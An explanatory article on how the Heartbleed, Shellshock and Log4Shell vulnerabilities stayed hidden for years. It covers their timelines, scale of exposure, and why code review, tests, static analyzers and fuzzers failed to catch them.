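# How Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell stayed hidden for years in widely used code

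## What were the three flaws, and how long did each go unnoticed?

Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell are security flaws in open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, Shellshock in bash and Log4Shell in Log4j, and all three programs ran on a large share of the world's computers. The public learned of Heartbleed in April 2014, when the flawed code had been open to any reader for about two years. Shellshock became public in September 2014, after about 25 years, and Log4Shell in December 2021, after about eight.

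Security researchers call a flaw a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to make software do something its owner does not want. A public catalogue gives each vulnerability a CVE number. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160 and Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228. Shellshock has six numbers because the first repair was incomplete and people kept finding related errors. The original one is CVE-2014-6271.

### The programs and their flaws

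OpenSSL is a library, ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. It handles the encryption behind HTTPS, the protected form of web traffic, and behind much email and private networking. Its heartbeat feature lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so a sender who overstated the length got back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private keys. Programmers call this a buffer over-read because the program reads past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data.

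Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands from a keyboard or a file and runs them. Like other programs, it receives named pieces of text, called environment variables, from the program that starts it. If a variable's text began in a certain way, bash treated it as the definition of a function (a small named routine) and also ran any commands that followed the definition. Some web servers put parts of a visitor's request into environment variables, so a stranger could send text that bash would run as commands.

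Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of what a program has done. It replaces marked pieces of text, called lookups, with values fetched from elsewhere. One kind of lookup used JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, which lets Java programs fetch objects by name, sometimes from another machine. Log4j also carried out lookups that appeared in the messages it was logging, so anyone who could get text into the log could make the program fetch code from a machine of their choosing and run it.

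All three flaws were in parsers, the parts of a program that read input and work out its structure, and each parser handled untrusted input, which is data that an attacker may have written. Heartbleed let an attacker read memory, while Shellshock and Log4Shell could let an attacker take control of the machine, and both scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

Most owners of affected systems had never chosen any of these programs by name. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) identified 74 distinct sets of vulnerable devices and software packages, including office printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. Someone who buys a security camera does not usually learn which encryption library is inside it. Bash could be just as hard to see, because many programming languages have routines that start the system's default shell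 behind the scenes, and on Red Hat, CentOS and Fedora Linux that shell was bash (Wheeler, 2014, *Shellshock*). Log4j was even harder to see, because developers had built it into thousands of packages that other developers then built into theirs. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to examine major security incidents, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that there was no list of Log4j's users, or even of the products that contained it.

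### The dates

"Time hidden" here means the time from the first release that contained a flaw to the flaw's public disclosure.

| | Heartbleed | Shellshock | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenSSL | bash | Log4j |
| Introduced into the code | 31 December 2011 | 5 August 1989 | 18 July 2013 |
| First affected release | 1.0.1, 14 March 2012 | 1.03, 1 September 1989 | 2.0-beta9, 14 September 2013 |
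| Reported to the project | 1 April 2014 | 12 September 2014 | 24 November 2021 |
| Publicly disclosed | 7 April 2014 | 24 September 2014 | 9 December 2021 |
| **Time hidden** | **2 years, 24 days** | **25 years, 23 days** | **8 years, 2 months, 25 days** |
| Finder | Neel Mehta (Google); independently, the Finnish firm Codenomicon | Stéphane Chazelas | Chen Zhaojun (Alibaba Cloud) |
| Kind of flaw | Buffer over-read | Text in environment variables runs as commands | Lookup in logged text fetches and runs outside code |

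The Heartbleed dates, from Durumeric and colleagues, are straightforward, but Shellshock's starting date was harder to establish. Early reports put it in 1992. In *when was shellshock introduced*, Chazelas (2014) took most of the blame for the confusion, because he had first said that the change log of bash 1.05 did not mention the feature, when it did. That log dates the feature to 5 August 1989 and the release of version 1.03 to 1 September. Chazelas had no copy of the 1.03 source code, so the evidence for that release is the log and postings from the time. Ramey (2014), who maintains bash by deciding what goes into the program and keeping it working, replied that both were accurate.

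How long Log4Shell went unnoticed depends a little on which start and end dates one uses. Ko requested JNDI lookups and supplied the code for them in *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, a feature request from July 2013. Apache, the foundation that hosts Log4j, dates the first release with the feature, a beta (trial) version, to 14 September 2013. Counting from that release gives about eight years, while counting from the first general release in 2014 gives about seven. Log4j's developers were discussing a fix in public by 29 November 2021, and the corrected code was in the public repository from 5 December, four days before a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat drew attention to the flaw. The finder's name comes from the vulnerability record at GCVE, a public database.

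Even with these adjustments, Shellshock stayed hidden for roughly three times as long as Log4Shell and twelve times as long as Heartbleed.

### How many systems were exposed

Heartbleed is the only one of the three flaws with a good measurement of how many sites were vulnerable, and even that is a range. Durumeric and colleagues ran their first scan two days after disclosure, when many operators had already repaired their servers, so they had to estimate how many sites had been vulnerable before the repairs. They calculated upper and lower bounds for the sites that offered HTTPS among the million most popular websites, as ranked by the company Alexa.

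Between about 24% and 55% of popular HTTPS sites were open to the attack, including at least 44 of the top 100. About 60% of the HTTPS sites supported the heartbeat feature, and 91% of those ran on web-server software known to be vulnerable, which gives the upper estimate of 55%. Some of those sites might have been running an older, safe version of OpenSSL, so for the lower estimate the researchers looked for sites that supported two newer versions of the encryption protocol, which OpenSSL had added in the same release as the heartbeat feature. In survey data from before the disclosure, 32.6% of sites supported them, and 72.7% of those used vulnerable server software, which gives just under 24%.

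Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found a lower figure. The heartbeat was switched on at 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its survey, which used around half a million certificates from trusted authorities. The two figures probably differ because they describe different populations. Durumeric and colleagues found that 60% of popular HTTPS sites supported the heartbeat, compared with only 11.4% of HTTPS machines in a sample of the whole public address space. From the same sample, they estimated that 2 million machines were still vulnerable two days after disclosure. This is probably an underestimate, because a bug made their scanner miss some vulnerable machines.

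CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed Log4j versions 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1 as affected and described the library as "very broadly used" in consumer and business services and in operational technology, the software that runs industrial equipment. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports 28.6 million downloads in the three months to November 2021, almost 7,000 open-source projects that depended on the library in mid-December, and hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices. Downloads are a poor guide to exposure, since one company may download a library a thousand times and another may copy it once into a product that sells in the millions. The Board better documents the work created by not knowing which systems were exposed, reporting that one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

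Wheeler describes the exposure from the bash flaw but doesn't count the affected systems. Counting them would be hard, because a machine with bash was open to attack only if someone could place text in an environment variable that reached bash, and this depended on details of each system. Debian and Ubuntu, for instance, used bash for commands that people typed and a smaller shell, dash, for commands that programs started, so they were less exposed than Red Hat, though not safe. Wheeler writes that he has "no idea" how many embedded devices contained bash.

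### Who knew before the public did

The times in the table end at public disclosure, but some people knew about each flaw earlier. Each finder first told the software's maintainers privately, six to fifteen days before the flaw became public. Mehta found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers the same day, eleven days before it told the OpenSSL team. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook also knew before the public disclosure on 7 April, while Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu learned of it when everyone else did.

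It is harder to tell whether attackers knew about Heartbleed during the preceding two years. Durumeric and colleagues looked for evidence by searching complete recordings of old network traffic for the telltale messages. The longest series of recordings came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Others came from a US supercomputing centre and from a honeypot, a machine set out to attract attacks, that had been running since November 2013. They found no attempt to use Heartbleed before its disclosure. The first one appeared 21 and a half hours afterwards.

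That is good evidence that attackers were not mass scanning in the periods recorded, but much weaker evidence that nobody knew about the flaw. The Berkeley recordings cover February and March of 2012 and 2013 and the weeks from 23 January 2014, about 150 of the 754 days for which the flaw was hidden. An attacker who picked a few targets elsewhere would have left no trace in them. Bloomberg News reported in April 2014, citing two unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed almost from the start and had kept it secret for its own use. The agency denied this. The recordings cannot settle the matter, because an agency keeping such a secret would have had little reason to risk exposing it by scanning the whole internet. Some researchers also interpreted old server logs as signs of attacks at least five months before disclosure, but the firm Errata Security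 replied that Masscan, a harmless scanning program, produced the same log messages.

Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently within two weeks of Mehta, which makes it harder to be confident that no third party had found it earlier and kept quiet.

Log4Shell has one confirmed use before its disclosure. A technology company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had seen the flaw in use over two days from 1 December 2021, a week after Alibaba reported it to Apache and a week before disclosure. The activity looked like someone testing the sample attack from Alibaba's report. The Board searched classified and unclassified government information and industry data, and found no other use before 9 December by groups from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or by anyone else. But it also notes that many organisations collect no information on Log4j attacks. The general danger was public by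 2016, when speakers at a security conference showed how attackers could abuse JNDI lookups.

The record for Shellshock is the thinnest of the three. Wheeler's timeline has no entries between the release of September 1989 and Chazelas's report of 12 September 2014, and the attacks he describes, including one involving a network of hijacked machines called wopbot, came after disclosure. Because a timeline doesn't involve searching old traffic, the 25-year gap is only weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw earlier. The evidence shows only that Shellshock was not publicly known during that time.

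### Ways of catching a flaw before release

Programmers have several common ways to find a vulnerability before anyone can attack it. The oldest is review, in which a second person reads the change. In static analysis, a tool searches the source code for flaws without running it. Testing involves running the program. For example, if a program accepts a date typed into a web form, an ordinary test enters 3 May and checks that the program stores 3 May. A negative test enters bad input, such as 31 February, and checks that the program rejects it.

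Fuzzing replaces hand-picked examples with a very large number of machine-generated inputs, most of them nonsense. It runs the program on each one and watches for failures, which can be hard to recognise. Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's behaviour on an input was wrong. In the ordinary test, the oracle is the known right answer, 3 May. Nobody can write down the right answers for a million random inputs, so fuzzing usually checks only whether the program crashed. A program that stores 31 February as a valid date does not crash, so the fuzzer misses the error.

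## Why did reviewers, tests and scanners miss Heartbleed?

Heartbleed was caused by a missing comparison between two numbers, and fixing it took only a few lines of code. Many tools are designed to find this well-known kind of mistake, yet an expert reviewer, OpenSSL's own tests and several commercial scanners all missed Heartbleed. The reasons differ for each safeguard, and most of them depend on details of the heartbeat message and the code that responded to it.

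### The message and the missing check

Browsers and servers encrypt HTTPS traffic with a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). A variant, DTLS, encrypts traffic sent as separate packets that may get lost, as in internet calls. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams defined the heartbeat for both protocols in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, an internet standard from February 2012 usually called RFC 6520. A heartbeat keeps an idle connection alive without repeating the exchange that set it up. On DTLS connections, it also helps find the largest packet the route can carry.

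The message starts with one byte that marks it as a request or a response. The next two bytes state the length of the payload, the content that the other side has to send back. The payload follows, then at least 16 bytes of meaningless padding. The whole message travels inside a container called a TLS record, and by the time OpenSSL reads the message, it has already stored the number of bytes that arrived. It therefore has both the record length, which describes what is really in memory, and the payload length, which is only what the sender has stated.

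Henson, in *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, added the feature to OpenSSL with code that included these three lines:

```
n2s(p, payload);
buffer = OPENSSL_malloc(1 + 2 + payload + padding);
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
```

The top line reads the stated length from the message and stores it as `payload`. The middle line sets aside memory for the reply: one byte for the type, two for the length, then room for the payload and 16 bytes of padding. The last line copies `payload` bytes into the reply, starting from where the sender's payload begins. No line in the function compared `payload` with the record length.

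The repair supplied the comparison. Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, made OpenSSL drop a message without replying if

1 + 2 + payload + 16 > record length.

The left-hand side is the space the message would take up if the stated length were true. If someone sends the word "hello" and correctly states a length of 5, the record and the sum are both 24 bytes, so OpenSSL replies. Now suppose a record is only 20 bytes long, which leaves room for one byte of payload, but the stated length is 65,535, the largest number two bytes can express. The sum is 65,554, which is more than 20, so the repaired code drops the message.

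The faulty code set aside 65,554 bytes for the reply and copied 65,535 bytes into it, starting from the one real byte of payload. Only the first 17 bytes copied, the payload and 16 bytes of padding, had come from the sender. The other 65,518 were whatever followed in memory.

In a comment beside the new check, Henson cited the rule in section 4 of RFC 6520 that such messages must be discarded. Robin Seggelmann, the standard's first author, had also written the code that didn't follow it.

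### The author and the reviewer

Seggelmann was a doctoral student at the Münster University of Applied Sciences when he sent his heartbeat code to OpenSSL in 2011. Henson, one of the project's four core developers, merged it late on 31 December, with a note that includes the line "Reviewed by: steve". The line shows that a second person looked at the code, but not what he checked or how long he spent.

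Seggelmann told the *Sydney Morning Herald*, "I missed validating a variable containing a length" (reported in the Los Angeles Times, 2014). He gave the interview partly to counter rumours that he had planted the flaw. According to the text in Zeus News, he called the error "quite trivial" but its impact severe, and said that the reviewer "apparently also didn't notice". The *Herald* identified Henson as the reviewer from OpenSSL's logs. The Register (2014) concluded that perhaps only these two people had studied the change to the 429,699-line program.

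Reviewers had little reason to suspect the code. A comment above the line that sets aside memory lists the parts of the reply and their sizes, and the sum is right. The function that sends heartbeats also contains a length check, which stops the program if payload and padding come to more than 16,381 bytes. But that function always uses 18 bytes of payload and 16 of padding, so the check could never fail. A reviewer who saw it could easily have thought the author had taken care of lengths, when he had checked only numbers he had chosen himself.

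Both men also went back to the code before the release. In the DTLS copy of the function, one line used the wrong pointer (a stored memory address), so it wrote the reply's random padding bytes over the incoming message instead of into the reply. On 27 February 2012, sixteen days before version 1.0.1 came out, Henson (2012) merged corrections from Seggelmann in *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support*. These probably fixed the pointer, which was correct by 2014. If so, the two people who knew the code best were working within a few lines of where the check belonged and still didn't see that it was missing.

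Missing lines are hard to notice, even in code that many people are reading. The heartbeat function also never checked whether the system had supplied the memory it requested. When Henson fixed Heartbleed in April 2014, he rewrote the memory request in the DTLS version but again left out this check. In *XXX_process_heartbeat() not checking return value of OPENSSL_malloc()*, Salz (2016) remarked "As if that was the only bug :)" when he closed a report about the missing check in June 2016.

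### A feature that was on by default and little used

Users find many of the errors in released software, but heartbeats seem to have had very few users. In *Patch fixing some heartbeat issues (vs latest git master)*, Böck (2015) asked OpenSSL's developers whether anyone had a real use for heartbeats, and said he had asked several times since Heartbleed without getting a reasonable answer. Dettman (2015), who worked on the encryption library BouncyCastle, replied that none of its users had ever requested them. Salz (2015) could see no use for them in TLS.

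Tuexen (2015), who co-wrote the standard, disagreed. He objected that the keep-alive signal in TCP, the transport layer under TLS, works on a timescale that is "not acceptable". The exchange records the opinions of a few developers a year after Heartbleed, not how many people used the feature. OpenSSL sided with the sceptics. Salz, in *Remove TLS heartbeat, disable DTLS heartbeat*, removed the TLS version from OpenSSL 1.1.0 and disabled the DTLS version by default.

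The flawed versions of OpenSSL instead included heartbeats by default, unless the person building the software set an option to leave them out. OpenSSL (2014) recommended that option in its security advisory to people who could not upgrade at once, but before April 2014 hardly anyone had a reason to set it. *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017), from Synopsys, which Codenomicon had become part of, adds that the flawed versions answered heartbeats even when the two sides had not agreed to use them, and before they had finished setting up the encrypted connection. Strangers could therefore reach this code on servers whose owners had no use for it.

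Heavier use of heartbeats might have led more people to read the code, but it would have been unlikely to expose the flaw directly. OpenSSL's own heartbeats always carry 18 bytes of payload and state a length of 18, so two OpenSSL programs could have exchanged them for years and every reply would have been correct.

### Tests that sent only valid messages

The same thing limited OpenSSL's tests. Seggelmann's patch also added a command to OpenSSL's test client and server that sent a heartbeat when someone typed the letter B. But the command called the ordinary sending function, which produces only messages whose stated length is correct. The build file for the TLS code listed only one automatic test program until after the disclosure. Laurie then added one for heartbeats in *Merge branch 'mbland-heartbeat-test-1.0.2' into OpenSSL_1_0_2-stable*. Mike Bland had written it on 12 April 2014, five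 days after the disclosure.

In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler (2014) calls test suites of this kind "mostly-positive". Developers write them because users complain when correct input gives a wrong result, and most users never try incorrect input. Two respected testing methods also tend to produce mostly positive tests. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test for what new code should do and then writes the code to pass it, and the literature on the method rarely discusses tests for what the code should *not* do. In interoperability testing, developers connect different implementations of a standard to see whether they work together. This is a good way to find misunderstandings of the standard, but every implementation is written to follow it, so none of them will send a false length.

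Like OpenSSL, Apple's implementation of TLS had a flaw that its tests missed. The 2014 flaw, nicknamed "goto fail", made it accept certain invalid certificates, the digital documents a website uses to prove its identity. The tests confirmed that it accepted valid certificates, but nobody had tested whether it rejected invalid ones of that kind.

One negative test would have caught Heartbleed. Under the standard, a message that overstates its length should get no reply, so the test could send such a message and fail if a reply came back. A tester could have arrived at this test by trying a wrong value in each field of the message, roughly as Wheeler recommends, without suspecting a buffer over-read or knowing how OpenSSL handles memory.

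Some projects find gaps in their tests with coverage tools, which record the lines of a program that run during testing. A heartbeat request that states its length correctly runs all three lines quoted above, so a coverage tool would have marked them as tested. These tools can't detect that a check is missing, which is why Wheeler concludes that even 100% coverage would not have been enough.

He is almost as doubtful about mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program to see whether its tests then fail. The code had no length check for the tool to change, though he says a change elsewhere might conceivably have revealed the over-read.

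### Scanners that lost the trail

Static analysis doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right input, so it might have made up for the weakness of the tests. Heartbleed even looks like a textbook case for taint analysis, which Lippert describes in *Heartbleed and static analysis*. The tool marks data from an untrusted source, and any data it affects, as tainted. It warns if tainted data can reach a "sink", an operation where it could do harm. In OpenSSL the source was the routine that reads from the network, and the sink was `memcpy`, the standard routine for copying memory, which copied as many bytes as the sender specified. Lippert considers sinks fairly easy to identify, but it is harder to decide which data to mark as tainted.

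Miller, Kupsch and colleagues ran several leading tools on the flawed code, and none found Heartbleed (*Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, 2016). They knew of no other tool that had found it before its disclosure. The commercial scanner Coverity had reported 151 defects in OpenSSL, but Heartbleed was not among them. Regehr, a computer scientist who went through some of these reports with his students, guessed that the tool had lost track of the data because the code reaches it through two pointers in succession. He also considered that two tainted bytes might have been too few to trigger a warning.

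Coverity's chief technology officer, Andy Chou, telephoned Regehr to show him a new analysis that detected Heartbleed, and confirmed that the existing tool had missed it. According to Regehr's *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, the route from the network to the faulty copy operation was too complicated for the tool. Changing its settings made no difference. In Black Duck's *detecting heartbleed with static analysis*, which is Coverity's own account, the engineers admit that they had trouble following the route by hand, even though they knew where it ended.

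The reviewer has less of an excuse than the scanners, because his task was easier. Working from the code alone, a scanner has to trace the data through the whole program to find out that the length came from outside. The reviewer could tell this from the function's purpose, which was to answer messages from the other end of the connection.

GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* explains why the bug was hard for another commercial scanner to find. OpenSSL used function pointers, variables that hold the address of the routine to run, to call both the routine that reads from the network and the one that allocates memory. A scanner that can't work out which routine a pointer refers to can't follow the data past that call. GrammaTech had an unfinished taint checker, a tool that tracks untrusted data, which did resolve these calls correctly. But it missed some of the subtler ways taint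 spreads, and its default settings cut the search short to save time.

Speed was one reason for such compromises, and avoiding false alarms was another. Regehr points out that a scanner that flags every line of code would be fast and would find Heartbleed. The hard part is finding real flaws without burying them in false warnings. A reader of his blog who had worked on an earlier scanner, PREfix, recalled that 99% of the warnings from its first attempt at taint analysis were false, although one of the real errors was in important encryption code.

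Makers of scanners therefore withhold uncertain results. Miller and colleagues point out that this leaves developers with no measure of confidence when a scan reports nothing, because only warnings can come with a confidence score. A developer who scanned OpenSSL and saw no warning about heartbeats could not tell whether the tool had found the code safe or had stopped without reaching a conclusion.

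CQual++, a free analysis tool, may have been an exception. Wheeler cites an anonymous report from April 2014 that it had found Heartbleed where proprietary tools had not. The report came after the disclosure, so the person knew what to look for. They also called the tool "a bit difficult to run and interpret", which may be why nobody had found the flaw with it earlier.

Stricter tools, such as Frama-C, also existed. Frama-C flags a piece of C code until it can prove that every copy stays within bounds, and Regehr is confident that it would have flagged the Heartbleed code. But he did not expect anyone to get all of OpenSSL through it in "a week or three". By 2014 programmers had many ways to catch this kind of mistake in new code if they planned for it from the start. OpenSSL was old, large and full of indirect calls, and the tools that could analyze it quickly took shortcuts. Once Coverity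 and GrammaTech knew about Heartbleed, both got their scanners to detect it within weeks.

### Fuzzers that waited for a crash

Finding an input that triggered Heartbleed was less of a problem for fuzzing. A fuzzer that fills in the fields of a heartbeat message at random will soon produce a message whose stated length is too large. OpenSSL would have sent back tens of kilobytes of its memory and kept running, so a fuzzer that detected only crashes would have missed the bug.

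Operating systems stop a program that tries to read memory outside the area assigned to it, but they do not check whether it has read past the end of one buffer into the next, since both belong to the same program. Writing past the end of a buffer often causes a crash because it destroys data the program needs later, while reading leaves that data intact. OpenSSL had also set aside enough room for the inflated reply, so copying data into it did not overwrite anything there. Many common safeguards detect only writes. One of them places a known value, called a canary, next to a buffer and checks later whether anything has overwritten it.

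Wheeler doubts some people's suspicion that encryption was the real reason fuzzers missed Heartbleed. A fuzzer without the right keys does not get far into an encrypted conversation, but testers can give it the keys, and this flaw could be reached without any.

A second tool, AddressSanitizer (released in 2012), could have turned the silent over-read into a crash. It adds checks when a developer compiles a program, and stops the program if it reads or writes outside a buffer. Later experiments confirmed that it catches Heartbleed if somebody sends a suitable message. So for most of the two years, developers could have combined a fuzzer with an address checker, and if anyone did so on this part of OpenSSL, they did not report the flaw. This would have taken more effort than it does today. Böck, who later found Heartbleed this way with the free fuzzer afl, believes that afl probably could not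 have found it in 2014, at least not easily.

### The dispute over OpenSSL's memory allocator

Another explanation, offered in the weeks after the disclosure, was that even an address checker would have been useless. Programs usually request each piece of memory from a standard routine called `malloc` and return it when they have finished with it. Address checkers use these requests to determine where each buffer ends. OpenSSL had its own layer on top of `malloc`, and this layer kept returned pieces on a list for reuse.

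Kupsch and Miller wrote in a paper of 22 April 2014 that this layer requested large blocks of memory and divided them into smaller ones. If that had been true, the over-read could have stayed within one large block, where an address checker would not have detected it. Wheeler repeated the claim in early versions of his paper.

This claim was wrong. Wheeler and another researcher, Chris Rohlf, each went through the code and found that OpenSSL did not cut up blocks in this way, and Kupsch and Miller corrected their paper in May. A reader of Regehr's blog had also pointed out that the memory involved in Heartbleed came from `malloc`.

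Regehr changed OpenSSL to call the standard memory routines directly instead of its own allocator, then ran Coverity again. The tool reported 173 new defects, mostly memory that the program used after freeing it or never freed. The allocator had been hiding these errors from the scanner, but Coverity still did not report Heartbleed.

Address checkers do miss Heartbleed over-reads that stay inside the buffer for incoming records, which held about 16 kilobytes according to Miller and colleagues. A message that overstated its length by a few hundred bytes would have got back leftover data from the same buffer, and an address checker treats that as a legal read. To trigger an error, the fuzzer had to state a length that reached beyond the buffer. A random two-byte number does that about three times in four, so this limitation would not have delayed the discovery for long.

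The correction implies that Heartbleed stayed hidden because nobody had combined suitable tools that were already available. Under the original account, more fuzzing of OpenSSL would have been useless, however careful the testers were. Wheeler also concludes that the allocator was too complicated if specialists could disagree about what it did.

### Two discoveries in two weeks

Wheeler writes that Neel Mehta and his team at Google found Heartbleed while reviewing source code. This account is third-hand, because Wheeler cites an article that relied on reporting in the *Sydney Morning Herald*. OpenSSL thanked Mehta in its advisory but did not mention his method. If the account is right, careful reading could find the flaw. Mehta's team would have been looking for vulnerabilities, though, which is a different task from deciding whether a new feature is ready to be added.

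Codenomicon's discovery is better documented, although much of the detail comes from the company itself, which sells the tool that found the bug. Wheeler names the engineers as Antti Karjalainen, Riku Hietamäki and Matti Kamunen, and gives the date as 2 April, twelve days after Google's discovery. They were developing SafeGuard, an extension to the company's commercial fuzzer, Defensics, and found the bug while trying it out on the latest versions of OpenSSL and a similar library, GnuTLS. Defensics uses a model of the protocol to produce messages that are correct except for one field, such as a length.

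Unlike an ordinary fuzzer, SafeGuard treated leaks of private data and ways around security checks as failures, so it had to examine the server's replies. The product manager, Sami Petajasoja, recalled that the only sign of trouble at first was the "suspiciously large size of the server replies". He thought a person would have found it very hard to spot among hundreds of thousands of lines of test logs.

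Codenomicon's discovery is the best evidence that fuzzing had missed Heartbleed because it lacked a suitable oracle, a check that would recognize the leak as a failure. Codenomicon could detect the bug from a reply that was far too long for the request, without needing a crash, an address checker or the source code. Synopsys lists flaws that the same team had found in OpenSSL and GnuTLS in 2004, 2008 and 2012, so these engineers had been testing such libraries for a decade. They found Heartbleed when they began to count a leak as a failure, though it is unclear whether their earlier tests had included heartbeats.

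Mark Cox of OpenSSL reasoned that leaving the flaw unrepaired had become riskier because two teams had found it at the same time, so the project released the corrected version that day.

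## Why did Shellshock stay in bash for twenty-five years?

The code behind Shellshock read only text that bash received from the program that started it. In 1989 that text usually came from the person using bash, who could run any command anyway. The code became dangerous over the next 25 years as other programs began passing strangers' text to bash, which still read it the same way. OpenSSL's heartbeat code, by contrast, was dangerous from its first release because it read messages from anyone on the internet.

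### How bash passed functions to other copies of itself

Each program on a Unix-like system, such as Linux or macOS, starts with a list of environment variables. Each entry has a name, an equals sign and a value, as in `LANG=en_GB`, which sets the language for messages. When a program starts another one, called its child, it normally passes on a copy of its list. Most programs look up the few variables they use and ignore the rest.

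Bash users can define functions, and they sometimes want a child copy of bash to have the same ones. The command `export -f` does this. The environment can hold only text, so bash writes the function out as the value of a variable. Suppose someone defines a function called `greet` that prints the word "hello". After `export -f greet`, a vulnerable version of bash gave its children this entry:

```
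greet=() { echo hello; }
```

The child copy of bash went through all its variables as it started up. If a value began with `() {`, bash treated it as a function. The code that did this was "very simple", according to Chazelas (2014), in *Shellshock timeline*. It replaced the equals sign with a space and ran the result as a command:

```
greet () { echo hello; }
```

The line was an ordinary bash function definition, so running it gave the child a working copy of `greet`. Running it did not print "hello", because defining a function does not call it.

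Bash should have stopped at the closing brace. But the routine it used, `parse_and_execute`, carried on and ran whatever commands came next. Suppose the variable contained something extra:

```
greet=() { echo hello; }; echo goodbye
```

Bash turned this into:

```
greet () { echo hello; }; echo goodbye
```

A semicolon separates two commands. The first defined `greet`, and the second printed "goodbye" immediately, although nobody had called the function. Any command could have replaced `echo goodbye`, and the variable didn't have to be called `greet`.

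Ordinary use never produced an entry like this. Bachmeyer (2025) points out in *How to do secure coding and create secure software* that bash never wrote anything after the closing brace when it exported a function, so importing its own exports could not reveal the fault. Similarly, the heartbeats that OpenSSL programs sent each other always had the correct length. Bachmeyer uses Shellshock as a counterexample to the claim that a program need not check data that it always writes itself.

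Users were also unlikely to trigger the import code by accident. A variable whose value happened to begin with `() {` would have caused trouble, but Ramey (2014) said in *Issues with exported functions* that this had never come up.

Chazelas wrote on Unix & Linux Stack Exchange that he doubts more testing in 1989 would have helped. A developer testing the feature would export a function from one copy of bash and check that it worked in another, which it did. Very thorough tests might have found problems when a function and a variable had the same name, or when the two copies of bash used different language settings. To find the vulnerability, the tester would have had to ask how someone could abuse the mechanism.

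People did find ordinary errors in the feature. One user reported that exported functions gained quotes and whitespace without bound (linguist, 2002). That error, too, concerned functions that bash had exported itself.

### How the starting date moved from 1992 to 1989

Early reports that dated the flaw to 1992 traced it to bash 1.13. On the evening of 3 October 2014, Chazelas told a security mailing list that the feature was "definitely not" in versions 1.05 or 1.12, and that Ramey had confirmed 1.13 as the first. About an hour later, Eric Kobrin of the network company Akamai posted a link to the source code of version 1.05, which contained the feature.

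*Shellshock timeline* (Riot, 2014) describes how a few volunteers tested old copies of bash. They built versions 1.12 and 1.13 on a 1996 edition of Linux, then found version 1.08.2 on a 1991 disk image for the Atari ST home computer. The oldest copy they could run was version 1.05 for Human68k, an obscure Japanese operating system. All four versions were vulnerable. Linus Torvalds mentioned bash 1.08 when he announced Linux in 1991, so the flaw was older than Linux.

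The change log shows that Shellshock entered bash after the first beta release, not at the very beginning as Riot suspected. Brian Fox, who wrote the first versions of bash, made the entry about exporting functions two months after that release. By the morning of 4 October, Chazelas considered the question settled.

The correction matters for explaining the delay because the web did not exist in August 1989. By 1992 it was just starting to spread, and a programmer might have been expected to think about it.

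### How strangers' text got into the environment

In 1989, whoever controlled bash's environment had usually logged in to the machine and could type commands there. Wheeler notes that anyone who can set any variable to any value already controls the program. For example, they could change `PATH`, the list of places where a shell looks for programs, to make the shell run a program of their own. Being able to add a command after a function definition gave them no new power.

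The web changed this through the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), a convention that lets a web server start a separate program to answer a visitor's request. The server passes details of the request to that program in environment variables. These can include the request's headers, which are lines of information the browser sends. The `Cookie` header, for instance, becomes `HTTP_COOKIE`. The visitor can put almost anything in the values. If the program was a bash script, or started bash for some small job, bash read these variables like any others.

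*Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014) lists several other routes. One was SSH, a system for logging in to a remote computer. Administrators can restrict an SSH user to a single command, for instance on a server where developers may store code but not run programs. SSH puts the command the user asked for into an environment variable, so a restricted user could get bash to run it anyway.

Another route was DHCP, which gives a computer its address when it joins a network. DHCP software on the computer often passes the network's answers to a shell script in environment variables, so whoever ran a hostile network could exploit the bug. The mail programs Exim and qmail could also pass a stranger's text to the shell.

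People who designed such systems had thought about dangerous variables, but mainly about their names. The prefix `HTTP_` stops a visitor from replacing `PATH`. In his answer to Deer Hunter, Chazelas gives the example of a web program that starts a shell only to run the fixed command `sendmail -oi -t`, which sends an email. A careful reviewer would check the text of the email but would have no reason to check `HTTP_COOKIE`, because neither the shell nor the mail program was supposed to use it.

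Weimer (2014) argued in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond* that bash was at fault for executing untrusted input, but also that this part of bash should never have been exposed to the network. He suggested that if someone had noticed the problem when the first CGI servers appeared, people might have called it a flaw in CGI rather than in bash.

In the same discussion, the security researcher Michal Zalewski (2014) was less sure that the danger began with the web. He guessed that Sendmail, a mail program older than bash, had been exposed "from day one". He also thought that the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988, should have made people question the assumption that nobody hostile could set a variable's value. But he admitted that this was easier to see in retrospect, since the code was older than most modern security practice.

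If his guess about Sendmail is right, the environment was already a little less trustworthy in 1989 than the usual account suggests. Either way, bash's growing exposure to untrusted input explains why a reasonable programmer could write this code and why it later became dangerous, but not why nobody noticed the flaw during the two decades when web servers were passing strangers' text to bash.

### A documented feature with an undocumented format

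One explanation is that people could not learn from the manual what bash did with its variables. The manual did mention that functions could be exported with the `-f` option so that child shells have them automatically. When a user complained about the documentation on the day of the disclosure, Wooledge (2014) quoted that sentence in *Issues with exported functions* and added, "Good luck finding that if you didn't know to look for it".

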